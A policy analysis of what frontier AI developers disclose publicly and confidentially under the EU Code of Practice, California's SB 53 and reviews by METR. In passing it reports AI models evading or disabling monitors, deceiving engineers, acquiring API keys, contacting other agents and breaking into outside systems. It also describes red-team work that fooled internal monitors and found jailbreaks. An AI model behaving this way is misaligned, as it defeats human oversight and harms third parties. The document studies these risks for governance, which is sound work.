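The random samples are harder to replace. OpenAI reports that Astra "arguably attempted" to contact other AI agents in 0.2% of runs on the planted-flag test. A reader with the transcripts could decide whether the model was trying to make contact or had done something harmless that looked similar. On September 9, OpenAI added chain-of-thought examples to a different part of the card, on models reasoning about how they will be graded. These examples help readers understand OpenAI's categories, but because OpenAI picked them, readers can learn little from them about how often its judgments were right.

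Random samples avoid that problem, but five is a small number. If a model misbehaves in 19% of runs, five random transcripts have about a 65% chance of including at least one case. If it misbehaves in 0.2% of runs, the chance is about 1%, and an official would need roughly 350 transcripts to have an even chance of seeing one. The Code partly addresses this by also requiring companies to provide any particular transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and by letting the AI Office ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples. For rare behavior, the Office has to either rely on the company to recognize the important transcript or request more samples.

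Developers have good reasons not to publish random samples. A transcript of a successful attack shows others how to repeat it, and a public test loses value once its questions end up in training data. Samples could also reveal private information, because OpenAI built many of its tests, including those for teenagers, from real conversations. These reasons are weaker for some evaluations. The office tasks with access errors seem fairly safe to publish, and embarrassment is a more plausible reason for withholding them, since a transcript of a model ignoring a restriction is much easier to quote than a percentage.

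### Security measures

The AI Office receives a company's security goal, which names the kinds of attackers the company intends to keep out, such as criminals or insiders. The company must list all its protections and explain how they meet that goal. If it departs from the protections listed in the Code, it must justify the alternatives. Models are exempt if they are less capable than a model whose parameters anyone can already download.

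OpenAI publishes part of this for Astra. It encrypts saved copies of the model, restricts access to them and isolates its internal work more strictly than before. It monitors all use of Astra with tools and can call in staff to stop a task. It also discloses that it paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements, which means some of its work with these models had been running without the safeguards it now considers necessary.

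OpenAI has a security reason not to list all its protections, since a full list would show attackers where the gaps are. Its section on internal deployment also does not say which attackers the protections are meant to stop, and security is a less convincing reason for that omission. A foreign intelligence service would gain little from learning that a company does not expect to keep it out, and would probably try anyway, while customers and legislators would learn something important. A company with that expectation would have an obvious reason not to state it publicly, but these cards do not show whether any of the three companies is in that position.

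### Plans and new techniques

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires a Model Report to outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including by using other AI systems. The report must also cover how future models may differ in capabilities and behavior, and any new safeguards the company plans to add. The AI Office will treat this information as subject to change, so a company can report a plan without promising to carry it out.

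The same chapter requires each signatory to estimate, in its risk management framework, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. This forecast would help the AI Office decide which tests it needs to understand before the next model arrives.

In Astra's card, OpenAI mentions plans for safety research, such as better tests of how AI agents communicate with each other. Readers learned about its product plans only as the products came out. On September 22, OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later one on "dots", always-on agents that use Astra. OpenAI was presumably working on all of these when it released Astra on September 3. If so, its Model Report should have indicated what was coming, at least in outline. The obvious reason not to publish such plans is that a rival could copy them or time its own launch to get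 ahead.

Measure 7.5, on changes to the risk landscape, provides the most interesting evidence about motives. The Code gives four examples of what a company should report:

- scaling laws (regular relationships between resources and performance) that suggest new ways to improve models;
- new architectures that materially improve efficiency or capabilities;
- training techniques that make it easier to spread training across many locations;
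- information about whether safeguards still work, such as a chain of thought that people find harder to read.

A rival would want to know about the first three. The last is bad news for the company and closely resembles OpenAI's disclosure, described earlier, that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors. OpenAI published that finding near the top of the card but left the details of its architecture and training method out of the section on those topics. This suggests that embarrassment is not the main reason for gaps in public cards, since the finding about monitors would have been one of the first things to leave out.

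This evidence is limited because outsiders can count only the embarrassing findings that companies publish. OpenAI might also have had other reasons to disclose this one. Researchers with access to Astra could have found the problem themselves, and OpenAI uses the finding to argue for research into other ways of auditing models. Still, the disclosure fits the rest of the comparison, in which the clearest gaps concern information that competitors could use.

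Google's card, for example, mentions "algorithmic improvements." Under Measure 7.5, Google had a duty to describe them to the AI Office only if they materially advanced the state of the art. A reader of the card can't tell whether they did.

### What cards contain that the law does not require

In some areas, the public card goes further than the Model Report has to. The Code requires the report to include only evaluations relevant to systemic risk, but much of OpenAI's card covers other results, such as health scores and tests of whether Astra refuses harmless requests. OpenAI did not have to publish these results, though the AI Office could probably obtain them on request because Annex XI, unlike the Code, asks for evaluation results without limiting them to systemic risk.

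Some of this material is detailed enough to check. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, Astra scored 68.2 before OpenAI adjusted for length. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because long answers can score higher without being more useful. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction is about 3.5 points, which matches the card's adjusted score of 64.7. Readers who think the penalty is too small can use the same figures to apply a different one.

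Mamirov and colleagues found that Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 also included interpretability studies, which examine what happens inside a model, and welfare assessments, which consider whether the model might have interests of its own. The Code does not list either among the required contents of a Model Report, although an interpretability study could count if it helped explain a systemic risk.

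These extras can be more useful to some readers than the confidential documents. For example, the company building a tutoring app can see in the public card that Astra did better than its predecessor in all six categories of tests for users under 18, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Annex XII would not have required OpenAI to share these results with the company.

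## What does California publish, and what does it keep confidential?

California's SB 53 divides information between the public and the state by subject. When a company releases a frontier model, it must publish a report about that model, and California officials have no right to a fuller version. The confidential filings instead cover serious incidents and the risks of using models inside the company. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office and the public can both receive an account of the same released model, and the Office's account is more detailed.

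### The frontier AI framework

Large frontier developers must follow the frontier AI framework they publish. The California Legislature listed ten subjects for it. Three are mostly administrative: the use of recognized standards, the procedure for updates, and internal governance. The other seven are:

- the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards it applies as a result;
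- how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- its use of outside evaluators;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Readers can then see if a company raises a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one. But the framework describes a general approach, so it does not have to include results for any particular model.

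### The transparency report

Results go in the transparency report that accompanies each new or substantially modified model. In that report, a developer below the revenue threshold must include only seven items: the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, their results, how involved outside evaluators were, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card that covers these points is enough, even if it leaves out test scores, sample outputs and the company's reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

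A release to a few selected customers also triggers the report, because "deploy" means making a model available to any third party for use. Giving the model to an outside group mainly for testing or development does not count as deployment.

### Redactions

A developer may redact these public documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. For example, a developer might explain that it removed two paragraphs on how its filters recognize questions about pathogens, because publishing them would help people evade the filters.

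SB 53 does not require a company to get official approval for a redaction or to send anyone the unredacted text. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 bill analysis, *SB 53*. Under SB 53, the unredacted copy that the company keeps probably matters most if the Attorney General investigates or sues.

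A developer can shorten its explanation of a redaction when the explanation itself would do harm. This largely answers the objection from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that even describing the redacted material could expose business strategies or weaknesses. A more serious problem is that the requirement to explain redactions applies only to text that a company wrote and then removed. A large developer only has to publish summaries, so it can leave out an awkward detail from the start and have no redaction to explain. The ban on misleading statements limits this, but a summary can omit details without being misleading.

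### What goes to Cal OES

Large developers must send Cal OES internal-use summaries every three months, unless they inform it in writing that they have chosen "another reasonable schedule". SB 53 does not specify what a summary must contain, and it does not expressly allow Cal OES to demand the assessment behind it. By contrast, the AI Office has a list of required contents for the Model Report and can ask for more.

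All frontier developers, large or small, must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
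- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES contains the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report later.

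These definitions leave out some events that most people would consider serious. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule unless somebody was hurt. The developer also would not have to file an incident report if a model deceived its testers during an evaluation designed to test for deception. The internal-use summary might be the only filing to include that result.

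Developers file both kinds of document through a secure portal. Cal OES links to the portal from its web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where it also invites members of the public to report incidents in confidence. The page does not show how many filings Cal OES has received or how many companies have submitted a summary.

### Who can see the filings

The need-to-know rule applies to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". On its face, this includes reports of incidents that happened during internal use. The exemption from the California Public Records Act is broader, covering internal-use summaries, all critical safety incident reports, and whistleblower reports from covered employees (staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents).

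Under section 22757.13, the Attorney General or Cal OES may send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The section has no provision for sending internal-use summaries to anyone.

The omission of the summaries from the sharing rule looks deliberate, because the same section's Public Records Act exemption lists all three kinds of document. If it is, legislators cannot get the summaries from Cal OES to learn what companies report about their internal models. Someone could still argue that the rule's silence is not a prohibition, and that a legislator investigating AI risk has a need to know.

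California also requires three annual reports, but none of them has to include anything from the internal-use summaries. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must report anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for employee reports. Both reports go to the Legislature and the Governor. The Department of Technology has to report only on whether the law's definitions need updating.

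The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the September 2025 version of SB 53 in a document also titled *SB 53* (2025). The committee describes the incident report as a public summary, but the bill only requires Cal OES to send it to the Legislature and the Governor. The committee also confirms that assessments of internal use remain closed to the public.

SB 53 has no provision that makes the contents of an internal-use summary public, and it sets no date for their release. A company may still publish its own summary.

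### A model used internally for five months

In the hypothetical example below, a large frontier developer starts using a new model internally on February 2, 2026, and releases it on July 2. It files internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter.

| Date | Event | What Cal OES learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 | Engineers begin using the model to write code | Nothing | Only the general approach to internal use in the framework |
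| March 10 | In a test of deception, the model turns off a monitoring tool and hides it | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| March 31 | The company files a summary | The test result, if the company includes it | Nothing |
| May 11 | During real work, the model deceives engineers to avoid monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| May 26 | The incident report is due | The date, a short description, why it qualifies, and that it involved internal use | Nothing |
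| June 30 | The company files another summary | The results of any new assessment, in summary | Nothing |
| July 2 | The company releases the model | The same as the public | Basic facts, with summaries of the risk assessments and their results |
| 2027 | Cal OES produces its first annual report | Nothing new | Perhaps that such an incident occurred, without the company's name |

The company knows about the March test three weeks before it has to tell Cal OES anything, and nearly four months before it has to publish anything about the model.

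The delay would have been longer if the company had chosen to file summaries only at the end of January and the end of July, because the model's entire period of internal use would have fallen between the two filings. Cal OES would have heard about the May incident but received no summary covering the model until after its release. SB 53 does not define a "reasonable" schedule, so it is unclear whether Cal OES could object.

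It is also unclear whether the public report on July 2 must cover the March test. A large developer has to summarize the assessments of catastrophic risk that it conducted under its framework, and the framework must cover internal use. Read literally, these rules would require the company to publish a summary of its internal-use assessment when it releases the model. The company could reply that the Legislature would not have created a separate, confidential channel for these assessments if the same information had to be published a few months later.

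The literal reading seems slightly better. The confidential channel would still have a purpose under it, because officials would learn about risks earlier and about models that are never released. In practice, though, the company makes the first decision, and a reader of its report would not know there was a March test to ask about.

If the company cancels the release, it owes no transparency report at all. The public might never learn that the model existed.

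### How the internal-use assessments became confidential

California's SB 53 was introduced on January 7, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). By July, the bill required large developers to publish "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use on their websites, on a schedule they set in their own safety protocols. They could redact these assessments on the same grounds as their other public documents. In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supported publication because the most serious risks might emerge well before release. It argued that publication would help "decisionmakers, experts, and the public" understand and prepare for them.

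The September 5 amendments replaced this duty with confidential summaries and weakened several other disclosure rules. The table compares the enacted law with the July version, which includes the changes that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed on with the committee.

| Subject | July 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-use assessments | Published, with redactions | Summary sent to Cal OES in confidence |
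| Safety protocol or framework | Published "in specific detail" | Published description of the company's approach |
| Decision to release a model | Published reasoning, process and limits of the assessments | No requirement |
| Outside evaluators | Published results, access, independence and any limits on what they could disclose | Published summary of how far they took part |
| Theft of model weights | Reported in every case | Reported if it results in death or injury |
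| First time a model crosses a danger threshold | Reported to the Attorney General | No report |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030, with a summary for the Attorney General | No requirement |

The third row is directly relevant to the gap in public system cards described in the previous section. The July text would have required OpenAI to publish its reasoning for releasing Astra and the limitations of the assessments behind that decision, but under the enacted law a comparison with an older model is enough.

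The Senate approved the amendments eight days after they were made. The Assembly committee reheard the bill on September 11, and the Senate vote followed on September 13, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025) reported. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

### The reasons for the change

The clearest explanation for the move to confidential summaries is political. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it among changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with the removal of independent audits and a lower maximum penalty. The committee still said that the most serious risks may emerge before release, but it dropped the sentence about helping the public prepare. It also now expected the bill to give "some insight" into companies' processes,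 rather than the "insight" it had expected in July.

At the hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener pointed out that the assessments concern models that companies have not yet released publicly. When a legislator asked whether the bill would stifle innovation, he cited confidentiality and the right to redact trade secrets among its protections. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, testified that the final amendments came from negotiations with the Governor's administration and other stakeholders. Nobody at the hearing explained why redaction, which was enough for the public documents, would not have been enough for internal-use assessments.

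The Legislature's official reason for secrecy, mentioned earlier, may be correct, but it does not seem to reflect a fresh look at how dangerous it would be to publish internal-use assessments. The California Constitution requires a finding that explains the need for secrecy in any law that limits access to public records, and the July version of the bill had almost the same sentence. In that version, it justified secrecy for incident reports, employee reports and audit summaries, while internal-use assessments were still going to be public. In September, the drafters removed audit summaries from the confidential list and added internal-use assessments.

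Industry groups made the security argument more fully. In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce compared detailed disclosure of cybersecurity practices to a bank posting a plan of its security cameras online. Coalition members also objected to confidential filing. In September, the Chamber and two technology associations called the quarterly schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries from Cal OES. They quoted the Governor's expert report, which advised care with specific details about concrete vulnerabilities, but according to the same passage, companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security. The passage therefore supports removing the details of a weakness from a public summary, which the July version of the bill already allowed.

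A better argument for confidentiality is that publishing even a heavily redacted assessment would reveal to competitors and foreign intelligence services that a powerful new model existed, perhaps months before its release. The timing alone might be very useful to them. But this argument is much weaker once the company releases the model, and the summaries stay confidential even then.

The amendments also give some reason to doubt that confidentiality makes companies more candid. If it did, one would expect the confidential filing to be more detailed than the public document it replaced. The law instead requires less detail, because the July version required the assessments themselves and the final version requires only summaries. Companies might have redacted most of the published assessments, and an honest summary written for officials might contain more, but SB 53 does nothing to ensure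 that.

### New York's RAISE Act

When California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote its two analyses, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had passed both houses of the state legislature and was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. Like SB 53, that version required a safety framework and incident reports, but it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also required independent audits, which the committee considered arguably the most significant difference from SB 53. It had no equivalent of California's transparency report for released models.

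These comparisons apply to the 2025 bill. New York finalized the law in 2026, and the final version may divide public and confidential information differently. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2027.

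## What have developers shown regulators and evaluators but not the public?

Outsiders can't read the filings at Cal OES and the AI Office, so they have to look at how companies have treated other confidential readers. The fullest record is of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has repeatedly given METR unpublished material, and METR has then published what it saw and whether it agreed with what Anthropic withheld. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although the companies give it access to their models. It has no legal powers, so it sees only what a company agrees to show it.

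### The first sabotage report

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic assessed the "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A model might poison the training data of its successors, for example. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received:

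- the full report, next to the version with Anthropic's planned redactions;
- a full draft of the review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team;
- sample data from the alignment tests behind the Claude 4 system card;
- the internal evidence Anthropic had used to rule that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy in its safety policy.

Anthropic redacted technical details of how it filters training data and trains models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. It said it did so to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR accepted both reasons and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the public text.

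Only two of the redacted items mattered to METR's own assessment. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. The other item described how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Both bear on whether the newer models could do much more than the older ones, so public readers have to take part of that argument on trust. METR also had to do this to some extent, because it could not directly verify the compute estimates.

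METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that Anthropic had not penalized the model in training for writing about scheming in its chain of thought. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers in order to check them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

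Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure could teach a model to hide incriminating reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later discussed the issue publicly in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic seems to have made an honest mistake, but confidential disclosure alone did not catch it, and METR had to ask a follow-up question.

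### The reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic again supplied the full text for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. The public version had five redactions. Anthropic labeled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It judged that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, but said Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside.

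METR learned more from its questions than from the redacted passages. It asked more than two dozen, and Anthropic's answers included several facts that were not in its report:

- An automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic then had people check those in a basic way.
- There were methodological problems in Anthropic's experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a hidden task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported.
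- Anthropic had more details about the model's tendency to acquire API keys (credentials for using software services), but no clear explanation for it.

The second of these made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth and slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR reviewed the passages that Anthropic wrote and then removed from its report, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out each of these private answers. SB 53's rule on explaining redactions also covers only text that was written and then removed. The more interesting omissions in this case were facts that Anthropic never wrote into the report.

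Anthropic had a general veto over the publication of METR's 2026 reviews and the right to redact confidential information from them. In March, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR was allowed to say publicly that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if it had never been published.

Anthropic did not use its veto in May, when METR published a much more critical review. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The threshold was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 believed it could. According to the system card, five had at first answered differently, and Anthropic had followed up with them.

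METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) draws on correspondence and a questionnaire that the public could not see. In the correspondence, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five employees surveyed had never directly answered that the model fell short. METR therefore called the published claim "not accurate" and expected Anthropic to correct it. The most skeptical answer available on the questionnaire was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 45% chance and one who saw none would have chosen the same answer. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it found Anthropic's published evidence inadequate and relied mostly on its own tests and the model's months of public use.

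### Four companies in one assessment

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with private information about how they use and monitor AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) and what had gone wrong. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

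The companies' information about architecture supported the finding that none of their most capable models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read the reasoning were likely to work. METR showed that an evaluator can use architectural details to answer a safety question without publishing those details. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, a claim that is harder for an outsider to confirm.

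A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, although they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes. In October, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise on OpenAI's internal monitoring, carried out with a Redwood Research employee, also found new vulnerabilities.

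### More access and more redaction

Anthropic gave METR its deepest access between August 12 and October 29, 2026, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR saw data on training and computation, test results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

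Including unreleased models raised the estimated speedup. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of test scores because it could include newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The difference is well within the uncertainty, but all of it comes from evidence outsiders did not have.

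This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the public must rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. For example, METR reported, without much confidence, that it saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as the blogger thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

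Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about.

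Anthropic has since agreed to looser terms for a separate program. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News article citing TechCrunch, reports that the six now have access to Anthropic's systems comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Under these terms, Anthropic gave up its veto and can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The reported categories do not obviously include training methods or computation, so METR might be able to publish some of the kinds of evidence that Anthropic cut from the November report.

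### Government institutes

Companies have also given governments things to test. Anthropic and OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that evaluate AI models, try non-public versions of their classifiers. These are separate programs that screen what users ask and what a model answers. The testers found prompt injections, requests disguised in ciphers, and "universal" jailbreaks that work on many kinds of question. The companies then used these findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

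Secrecy has a clear security purpose in this case, because a working universal jailbreak is dangerous until the company fixes it, and the testers need access that an attacker would also want. But the institutes were looking for flaws on the companies' behalf, and companies welcome that scrutiny more than an official asking why they released a model.

### Who heard first about the 2026 incidents

Incidents are a harder test of disclosure because companies have a reason to delay bad news. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic reported on July 30 that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. Captain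 Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* gives the same date. The evaluations went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The European Commission says both companies told it about the July breaches before they became public. In OpenAI's case, the Commission presumably means that OpenAI reported its role before that role became public, since the break-in itself had been public for four days when OpenAI traced it to its agents.

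A later incident involved access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it 10 to 40 days later, on September 10. For comparison, the Code of Practice gives signatories 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, to report a serious incident to the AI Office. If this incident counted as serious, OpenAI would have met that standard only if it had learned of the incident on August 26 or later.

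California might not have been entitled to a report on any of these events, because SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident usually excludes break-ins that injure nobody.

### A proposal for internal models

What companies have shared so far has depended largely on who asked and what they negotiated. Charnock and colleagues at MATS Research propose a standard list of what companies should disclose about models they use internally for sensitive work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. They include models that are also on sale, because those can do sensitive work inside the company too. They did not measure what companies tell regulators.

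| Category | Examples | Main risks of disclosure | For the public | For regulators or trusted third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores, relation to released models, share of internal computing | Reveals strategy, pushes rivals to speed up | Scores and general summaries; model family after a short delay | Detailed use of computing; model family at once |
| Usage | Tasks, how long models run unsupervised, human review of training changes | Reveals workflows, attracts criticism | A general account of the tasks | Specific workflows and degree of autonomy |
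| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, stress tests, misalignment scores | Exposes weaknesses, shows inadequate safeguards | Alignment methods, general or redacted account of safeguards | Security-critical details of safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, staff access, response to incidents | Shows poor internal processes | General summaries | Who has access, details of audits |

The group suggests a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. If a company will not disclose everything, the group would start with four subjects: which worrying behaviors the company monitors for and how it plans to respond, how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards they have, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

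Charnock and colleagues' division between public and private information is less firm than it looks in the table. They let companies decide for now what to publish and what to keep private, and they ask for future work to settle the question. They also concede that confidential reporting cannot remove every reputational risk, because a regulator may dislike what it reads. They cite METR's related worry that pressure to publish could discourage a company from examining itself too closely.

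The most debatable claim is that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because written reports can later be used against them. That may deter deliberate lies, but it does little about wrong answers that the company believes. Anthropic's first answer about its training pressure could have stayed in a regulator's files for years if nobody had asked for details.

### Why companies shared what they did

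The private material that evaluators have described mostly covers how companies train their models, how they use them internally, the raw evidence behind test results, and weaknesses in monitoring and safeguards. Legal duty explains little of this sharing. Anthropic sent METR its first report before SB 53 became law, and *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) describes the exercise as practice for possible future obligations under the company's own policy. Meta gave METR access to its internal models after refusing to sign the Code of Practice. Incident reports are the exception, because the Code's reporting duty bound both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Commission, both companies told it about the July breaches first.

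Security explains why companies withhold the details of classifiers and monitors, but only one of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report was for public safety. Commercial sensitivity accounts for the other four and much of what Anthropic cut in 2025. It also fits the change in Anthropic's redactions over time, from a few passages when METR was reviewing safety arguments to most of the best evidence when METR was studying what makes Anthropic's research faster. McCandlish's safety argument may be sincere, but it supports withholding exactly the same information as the commercial one, so outsiders cannot tell how much it affects what is withheld.

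Reputation is the hardest motive to assess. Anthropic could have blocked METR's finding that a published claim was inaccurate, but did not, which counts against the idea that it hides whatever is embarrassing. But Anthropic invited these reviews, and a company that expected to come out badly could have declined to take part. A company may also gain more from being seen to accept criticism than it loses from the criticism itself. The November report appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, according to Scripps News.

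## Can regulators check what they are told in confidence?

METR found the mistake in Anthropic's account of its training by asking a follow-up question, which it could do only because Anthropic had invited the review. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, and access to the models for expert testing, without an invitation. By early December it had demanded documents, but there was no public sign that it had demanded access to a model. Cal OES is in a much weaker position because SB 53 gives it no express power to test a model or demand the evidence behind a company's summary.

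### What the AI Office can do

Articles 90 to 93 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, give the AI Office and the Commission powers ranging from talking with a model's provider to requesting the model's recall. They do not have to work through these powers in order.

1. The Office can open a structured dialogue with a company before it makes a formal demand. Before asking for access to a model, for instance, it can use the dialogue to learn how the company tested the model and what safeguards it has.
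2. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a company to hand over its documentation and any further information needed to judge whether it complies. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for misleading answers, according to a legal guide on Mondaq.
3. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office, can send it a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its other powers, but it doesn't have to.
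4. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model if the company's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It must consult the AI Board first, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. The European Commission's *Article 92* page adds that a request for access must give reasons and a deadline.
5. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to meet its obligations, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

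An evaluation would settle some claims better than others. If a company reports that its filters block nearly all dangerous questions about biology, officials can try to get past them through the interface customers use. If the company reports that it never penalized a model's chain of thought in training, testing the finished model would reveal little, and the Office would need the training code and records.

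According to the law firm CMS, a draft of the detailed rules provided for access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the final rules entered into force on August 10, 2026, and cover the technical means of access and the selection of independent experts.

It is less clear whether the Office can question staff, as METR asked to do at Anthropic. Mondaq describes a power to interview people and inspect premises, but only for AI systems under the Office's exclusive supervision, not for models themselves. The Office might be able to question the same employees while investigating a chatbot the company built on its own model, but only about matters related to that investigation.

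### The first requests

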